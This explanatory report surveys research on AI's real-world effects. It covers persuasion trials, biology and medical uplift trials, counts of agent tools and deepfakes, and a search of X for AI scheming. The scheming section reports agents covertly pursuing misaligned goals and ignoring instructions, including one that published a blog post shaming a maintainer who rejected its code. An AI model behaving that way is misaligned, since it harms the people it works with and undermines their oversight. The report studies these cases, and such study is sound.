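The trial guidelines contain 33 recommendations. Many are standard in medicine, such as registering the analysis plan in advance, choosing one primary outcome and measuring participants' skills before assigning them to groups. Others concern AI more directly. The comparison group should, where possible, use the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better layout isn't attributed to AI. Researchers should record the exact model version and prompts, and track how much each person uses the system. They should also look for harms such as loss of skill, even when performance improves.

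The guidelines add a principle of transparency to the four kinds of validity. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At higher levels, they share their data, let an independent party confirm that everything is there, and have others repeat the work. Repeating an analysis matters even when the data stay the same. In a large project in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate.

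The most immediately useful part may be a template for stating a result. It requires the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. The claim that "AI makes people better scammers" omits most of these.

Following all 33 recommendations would be expensive, and researchers have not yet tested whether doing so improves studies. The guidelines also leave out natural experiments, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought were underused. For example, if a company releases a feature region by region for technical reasons, researchers can compare regions without recruiting anyone or persuading a comparison group to avoid AI.

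### Political influence

AISI researchers have run two sets of experiments on political influence, and the results seem to conflict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger set, which recruited 76,977 UK adults for three experiments with 19 language models. *Science* published the results in December 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

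Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A model then tried to move them towards a set position in a conversation of two to ten exchanges, and they rated the statement again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points on average. GPT-4o's 200-word written messages moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of GPT-4o conversations remained.

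Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. But the persuasive methods often made models less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up in a separate test did not make it significantly more persuasive.

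The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. If a long trial had switched from one version to the other partway through, researchers could have mistaken the effect of the switch for a difference between early and late participants.

These effects are relative to having no persuasive conversation. A political campaign without AI could still send human volunteers, so its gain from AI depends on how the model compares with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human experts, including elite competitive debaters, and found that AI was more persuasive.

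The second set of studies concerned people looking for information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to research politics or current affairs, an estimated maximum of 13% of eligible voters. But when the survey asked about sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots. Estimates of use therefore depend on how researchers define it and ask about it.

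The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 people. Each person researched two of four political topics, using either a chatbot or internet search, and rated true and false claims before and after. Both methods increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones. In the statistical model, the effect of research on people's ability to tell true claims from false ones was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed that effect by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly faster, in about 18 minutes rather than 20.

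The conclusion that chatbots work as well as search is reasonable, but less certain than it sounds. That interval is compatible with a difference a third to a half as large as the effect of research. Luettgau and colleagues report that the interval contains their whole range of negligible differences, whereas a firm finding of equivalence would require the interval to lie inside that range.

The second trial, which had 1,711 participants and did not involve web search, compared an ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to persuade users or to flatter their existing beliefs. It found no difference in what people learned. This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed people towards the truth about as often as away from it, the effects could have cancelled out in the average.

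The apparent benefit of a chatbot also depends on what it is compared with. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that Americans using ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet resources, but about as much as people using Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot or a digital voter guide containing official information, and the chatbot group answered in-depth questions better.

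### Persuasive power and misinformation in ordinary use

The two AISI studies can both be right because they estimate different quantities.

| | Persuasion experiments | Search trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Argued for a set position | Answered the user's questions |
| Comparison | No persuasive conversation | Internet search |
| Outcome | Agreement with a political opinion | Belief in true and false claims |

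A model can change someone's opinion with accurate facts, or misinform them without changing their vote. The persuasion experiments indicate what a campaign or a hostile government could do with a model built to persuade. The search trial is closer to everyday use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of users' requests in real political conversations with AI.

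Neither study measures the effect on a whole electorate, which also depends on how many people have such conversations. Suppose a persuasive chatbot moves each user by 10 points, 5% of voters talk to it, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters would be

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

That might matter in a close election, but it is one-fiftieth of the effect in the trial. Exposure is the least certain of these numbers. Participants in the persuasion experiments talked for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. But they had already signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political arguments with a machine.

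The search trial covered only one country and four issues, and did not include models known for strong political bias. Search engines now often show AI summaries, so researchers running a new trial would have to decide whether the comparison group could see them. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found AI does increase belief in misinformation.

### Consent, deception and the Reddit experiment

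Ethics boards approved the persuasion experiments, and all participants gave informed consent. Luettgau and colleagues also told their participants the full aims of the research afterwards. This is particularly important in persuasion research because the experiment may leave people with changed opinions or false beliefs.

Consent makes these studies less realistic, because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without telling the forum's users. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For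 some replies, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators had not given permission. The researchers defended the study by saying that its subject was important, that disclosure would have made it unrealistic, and that they had checked each comment for harmful content. After strong objections from users and from Reddit, they decided not to publish the results.

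Their draft had reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Ethics aside, this ratio is weak evidence about AI's advantage. They randomized which version of the AI replied to a post, but human commenters chose where to reply and how much effort to make. The people posting had also asked for counterarguments, so they may have been easier to persuade than people elsewhere.

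The people on the forum had no chance to refuse, and some were discussing painful subjects with accounts they believed belonged to fellow victims. The trial guidelines allow deception only with an ethics board's approval and a full explanation to participants afterwards. The argument for secrecy is that a real influence campaign wouldn't announce itself, so a trial in which everyone is on guard could underestimate the danger. A better design would recruit volunteers to a private forum, warn them that some members might be AI, and reveal which ones at the end. The warning might make them more suspicious than ordinary users, but researchers could estimate this effect by randomly varying its wording.

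## Why strong test scores may not become human success

Researchers have tested language models in laboratory biology and medical advice, both alone and when used by ordinary people. The models scored well on written tests in both fields. But in the most realistic trials, people with a model did little or no better than people who relied on the internet and other everyday sources.

### Biology on paper

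AISI tests models on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, most with PhDs, scored 38%, while the best models scored up to about 61% by 2025. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%.

AISI also studied whether models help non-experts write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Participants who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

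An odds ratio is easy to misread. If *p* is the probability of success, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that 20% of the internet group succeeded. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 1.175/2.175, or about 54%. The ends of the interval correspond to 41% and 66%. Multiplying the 20% itself by 4.7 would wrongly give 94%. If only 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would raise the success rate to less than 5%.

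*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI therefore still got most answers wrong, but they beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

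The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of those questions online. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task in which novices with and without AI received the key scientific paper, so much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information.

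### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The largest test of whether such help carries over to physical work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 with the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers.

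Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. The tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
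|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close (*P* = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). This result needs caution because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and people who kept attending may differ from those who stopped.

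AI seems to have helped people get further in tasks even when they didn't finish them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

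AI can help people make progress on single tasks without helping them complete the whole sequence. If AI raised success at cell culture from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, the share of people completing the core tasks would rise only from 6.6% to 8.2%, because most people would still fail at DNA assembly.

A smaller study shows why this kind of detail should be recorded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) followed ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience as they attempted a common three-day experiment. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With four finishers among ten people, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second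 attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three with only the internet, and staff had helped people who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that significance tests make little sense for such studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and recording the mistakes in each. They also want researchers to treat direct observation as a main outcome. While preparing the study, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a success rate wouldn't have revealed.

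The advice about observation is good, but the case against statistics goes too far. Variation between people is a reason to randomise and to recruit more of them. Watching five people can show how a model misleads its users, but not how often it helps. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records offer some evidence on both questions. However, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so an early failure hid any effect AI might have had on their later work. Testing the segments separately would have avoided this weakness.

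### Chatbots and medical advice

In the medical trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

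The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

| | At least one relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

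People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of people without a chatbot would have done so.

The models lost a good part of their advantage before they gave advice, and an even larger part afterward. On average, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. Users then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

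The 95% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. Doctors had already selected the symptoms and written them down clearly, which is much of the work of a consultation. The models were also worse at choosing a course of action, so even users who followed their advice perfectly would often have made the wrong choice.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the real users' scores.

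### Testing the explanations

The obvious reason good written advice might fail in a laboratory is that the reader lacks hands-on skill. Much of what biologists know is tacit and learned by doing, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see techniques demonstrated.

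Lack of hands-on skill probably held the novices back, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it fits the results for individual tasks poorly. Cell culture relies heavily on manual skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the evidence that AI helped is strongest there. AI users did no better at DNA assembly, where they first had to choose the right materials from a list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The medical trial also produced a large gap without requiring any manual skill.

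Poor questions mattered in the medical trial. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Blaming only the users would be unfair, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter and doctors learn to ask.

The evidence from biology is less clear. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But neither uploading images nor heavier use of the models predicted success at cell culture. By contrast, AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model.

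Neither finding shows whether more use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. Hong and colleagues' estimate is also too imprecise to exclude a substantial benefit. A better test would randomly assign some participants to longer training, or to a model that asks them for missing details.

Another part of the medical gap came from users ignoring good advice, which they had trouble telling from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a dangerous brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

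In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers. More trust would have helped on benchmarks where the models outperformed their users, but it could have done harm in the laboratory, where the advice was often wrong. The right response when people ignore AI advice therefore depends on how accurate the advice is, and an average benchmark score is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular step.

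In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, made weak models a more convincing explanation of the laboratory result. It presented an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial. The analysis found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to join them. It also found that the models of 2026 gave more accurate advice of this kind than those of mid-2025.

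The trial's result is compatible with models outscoring experts on tests, because the tests covered different things. AISI's tests had also found that models struggled to design a complete piece of DNA from start to finish, even though they did well on questions and troubleshooting. That finding was a better guide to the trial's result than the headline scores. Occasional errors also matter more in a long piece of work than on a benchmark. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time on each of ten independent decisions, it will be right on all ten only about 35% of the time. People can recover from a mistake by trying again only if they can tell which advice caused it, which novices often can't do.

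The models in the medical trial date from 2024 and are now far out of date. But a lack of medical knowledge can't explain why users named so few relevant conditions, because the models nearly always named one when tested alone. Newer models may be better at asking questions and explaining which possibility is most likely. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results for users, and finding out would require a new trial.

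The laboratory trial had too few participants, which is a serious problem. When they planned it, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that they calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The medical trial doesn't have this problem. It collected 600 responses for each group, and in its main result on naming conditions, people without a chatbot did significantly better.

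Poor communication and difficulty judging advice therefore explain most of the gap between test scores and human success in medicine. In biology, incorrect advice at the hardest step is the best-supported explanation for the lack of a large effect, though there were too few successes to rule out a modest one.

### What a null result rules out

For the core laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. This is strong evidence against the rise of about 22 points they had planned for and the 15 points that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

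It is also evidence against assuming that the result for written protocols carries over to completing the work. If an odds ratio of 4.7 applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the rate would rise by 18 points to about 25%. With those models and in that time, being much more likely to write a feasible protocol evidently did not make novices much more likely to complete the work.

The trial doesn't rule out a doubling from 6.6% to about 13%. Even an increase that small might matter a great deal for a harm that could kill many people. The trial also doesn't rule out larger effects for trained biologists, teams, or people with more practice or better tools. It doesn't show that the nine people who succeeded could make a dangerous virus, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one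 project.

The result still changed some experts' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, though some of them may have just copied each other. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. The smaller increase is reasonable because laboratory work is one of several steps, and most people who could do it don't want to cause an outbreak.

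It is also hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with new models. One of this trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, the author would rely on benchmarks between trials, and proposes a trial about twice a year to check them. This schedule would work for a model that stays on a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, but that finding would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can already download.

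## Data collected from the web

Trials are slow, and they show only what people do when researchers give them a model and a task. Records on the web build up as people use AI for their own purposes, so researchers can study millions of users within days. But researchers did not assign these users to groups, and most of the records exist for purposes other than research.

### Five kinds of record

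| Record | What it can count | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped posts | What people choose to say about AI in public | Anyone the platform admits, often for a fee |
| Software and model registries | Published tools and models, and often their downloads | Almost anyone |
| Incident databases | Cases that someone reported and the database accepted | Anyone |
| Company usage logs | Conversations and actions on one company's service | The company and any outsiders it admits |
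| Donated data | Conversations that users agree to share | Researchers who can recruit donors |

Scraped posts are quick to collect. AISI, for example, counted Reddit posts during a chatbot outage. Incident databases are slower, since a report can take months to reach one (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). The databases also depend heavily on journalists, which adds to their bias towards striking cases.

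One news story can also appear as several entries. In January 2026, the OECD's incident monitor published *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* and, two days later, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*. Both entries cover the same affair, which involved about 3 million images according to the second. It could be counted as one incident, two incidents or about 3 million, depending on whether the unit is the affair, the entry or the image.

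Usage logs would be the best source on how criminals use a model, because they could show how often a gang asks for scam scripts and whether it gets them, though not whether any customer paid. Each company also sees only its own service, and none sees what people do with a model they have downloaded.

Figures from different logs can look contradictory. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), by Stein of AISI and Oxford, compares several companies' published data. Computing and mathematical work made up 6.5% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. In late 2025, it made up 36% of conversations on Claude.ai and 52% of use through Anthropic's interface for developers. Some of the difference is real, because developers program more than the general public, but some comes from how each study assigned conversations to occupations.

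Donated data can cover several companies' products, and researchers can link the conversations to a questionnaire about the donor's life. But donors select themselves and can leave out anything embarrassing. Scammers won't donate their conversations with chatbots, so researchers studying fraud might get only a victim's conversation with the scammer.

### AISI's count of agent tools

An AI agent can act only through the software it can access. Many agents get this access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a bank balance or sending a payment. Developers publish many of these servers on public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can count them.

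AISI used data from the web to study how much control over money developers were giving to agents. It gathered 27,899 listings from GitHub, a registry called Smithery and Anthropic's official list, and identified more than 1,000 public finance servers. A language model assigned each server to one of five levels of autonomy based on the server's description and tools, and people reviewed the model's work. AISI then calculated each level's share of the servers published each month from December 2024 to July 2025. The share of servers in the top two levels, which let an agent carry out transactions, grew over this period, most sharply between June and July. AISI did not test whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

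Stein extended the method to all subjects. A search found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers without a single star (a GitHub user's bookmark), and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard entries that weren't really servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act by changing something outside the agent. It also rated servers from 0 to 4 for payments:

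| Rating | What the server lets an agent do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | View payment information |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through a third party, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, as with cryptocurrency |

To check the labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 72% of the time on whether a server gives access to an unrestricted environment, such as the whole web. Some agreement happens by luck, so Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for the first question but only 0.3 for the second. Stein's finding that unrestricted tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads is therefore less certain than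 the findings about tools that act.

The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase isn't by itself evidence that developers were turning towards payments, because the number of tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* that the security company Island had scanned 475,865 tools from 33,563 server "builds" by August 2026. A build may not be the same unit as one of Stein's servers, so the two counts don't give an exact growth rate.

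### From publication to use

A published tool can do harm only after someone installs it, connects it to an agent and gives the agent a reason to use it, which never happens for many tools. Tools for business, finance and customer service make up 18% of published tools but only 4% of downloads, so counting published tools overstates their importance. It understates the importance of action tools, which make up 36% of published tools but whose share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to about 65%.

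Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A coding agent may reinstall the same server each time it starts on a new virtual machine, while a server that runs remotely may need no download. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The tool-level figures also count one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has eight tools that act and two that read, each download adds eight uses to the action total, even if the agent only reads. One wrong label on a popular server could also noticeably change the result, because 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads on one of the two registries that supplied the download data.

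Inspecting computers gives better evidence that an agent is installed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that looks for unauthorised agents on company machines. The software reads configuration files, which show that an agent is installed and which servers it can reach, even when it isn't running. But it reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has set up for a single project. Learning what an agent has done also requires a record of its actions, which outsiders seldom have.

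Counts of published tools may become a less reliable measure of demand as software becomes easier to write. If a developer can produce a server in an afternoon, its existence is weak evidence that anyone wants it. The share of new servers with traces of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

Such counts are still useful as an early warning. In December 2024, a volunteer published a server connecting agents to Google Calendar, four months before Anthropic built that connection into Claude and eight months before OpenAI built it into ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* describes the project as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. A sudden rise in the number of payment tools would be a good reason for a financial regulator to ask companies for their usage data, but it would not show that agents are already moving large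 sums.

### Finding rare cases with an imperfect classifier

Researchers looking for harm usually have to find a few relevant posts among many irrelevant ones. Suppose they collect a million posts, of which 1,000 describe a real scam involving a chatbot. Their classifier flags 90% of the relevant posts (its *sensitivity*) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (its *specificity*). It therefore flags 900 relevant posts and 9,990 irrelevant ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged posts are relevant, and the raw count is almost eleven times the true number.

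If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can recover the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here it gives

$$\frac{0.01089 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001$$

or 1,000 posts in a million.

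For rare events, the corrected count is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. The researchers would estimate about 1,560 relevant posts if they assumed a specificity of 99.05%, but about 440 if they assumed 98.95%. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, they would have to label roughly 40,000 irrelevant posts by hand.

Researchers can correct the count with less work by checking a random sample of the flagged posts. If 41 out of 500 were correctly flagged, then about 893 of the 10,890 were. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 990, with a margin of error from roughly 700 to 1,300. The researchers still need to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the 100 missed posts are scattered among 989,110 that the classifier did not flag. A random sample of a thousand of those would probably contain none. Researchers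 can partly solve this by taking cases already known from another source, such as police records, and checking how many the classifier finds. Without an estimate of what it misses, the corrected count of flagged posts is only a lower bound.

Posts flagged by mistake can also create a false trend. If the number of posts about chatbots doubles while the number describing scams stays at 1,000, the number of flagged posts rises from 10,890 to 20,890.

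A second classifier may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search for security flaws in MCP servers. An agent using Google's Gemini model flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second agent using the same model removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent using a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which upheld only 438, or 19%. That model could be wrong too, so people reviewed the 438.

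### Agents that act against their users' wishes

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used this kind of search to look for AI *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation.

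| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model, told to keep doubtful cases | 183,420 posts |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates and experiments | 698 incidents |

To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. They checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They also told the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to mark down jokes, promotions and ordinary errors, and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

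Two experts scored 52 posts to test the method. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is good evidence that the model judges posts much as experts do, but it doesn't show how many of the 895 posts were genuine. Only 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% could produce the entire total. A test on 52 posts, which the researchers had picked to include examples of each behaviour, can't rule out a rate that low. Experts could settle the question by checking a random sample of the 895. The 516 incidents that scored exactly 5 are the most doubtful, because that score allows for partial evidence or some concern about credibility.

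Some individual cases are much stronger, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. The highest-scoring case, with 8 out of 9, involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

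Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of screened posts rose only 1.7-fold. Even if all 65 early incidents were false positives, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 false positives in the last month, so growing discussion of the subject doesn't explain the increase.

It still doesn't follow that agents became more likely to misbehave. Leaving false positives aside, the number of incidents found is

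$$R = U \times r \times q \times s$$

where *U* is the number of times people use agents, *r* the chance that the agent misbehaves, *q* the chance that the user posts about it, and *s* the chance that the search finds the post. If use doubled and users became 50% more likely to post, *r* would have to rise only 1.6-fold to give a 4.9-fold increase in *R*. The study has no measure of *U*, so it can't say how often agents misbehave. Its authors compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is apt, because regulators use such reports to spot problems that need investigation, and they need other data to find out how common a side effect is.

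### Counting sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images of identifiable people. Researchers can count either the images or the models that make them.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site where people share image generators, for every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which people had downloaded a total of 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were small add-ons to a general image generator, and a user can train one with as few as 20 pictures of a person. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

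A tag is only a proxy for what a model does, so the researchers also labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and another site, Hugging Face, by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. This second sample left out models with few downloads, so it is more representative of the models people use than of everything on the two sites.

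Neither the number of models nor the number of downloads shows how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but uploaders may avoid these words because Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people. Users run the models on their own computers, where one download might lead to no images or to thousands. A few enthusiasts can also greatly increase the number of models, and one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues measured a hazard, which is how easily people could get the means to make deepfakes, and their download figures roughly indicate demand.

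Sexualised images became easier to count when Grok, the chatbot on X, began posting them at users' request around the end of 2025. The New York Times (2026), AI Forensics (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026) and the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each made an estimate.

| Source | Images analysed | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
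| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The newspaper's share implies 1.8 million images and CCDH's about 3 million. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. AI Forensics reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, which would put such women in about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's figure. The methods also differed. According to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, one AI model detected women, another classified whether the image was sexual, and staff then checked a selection.

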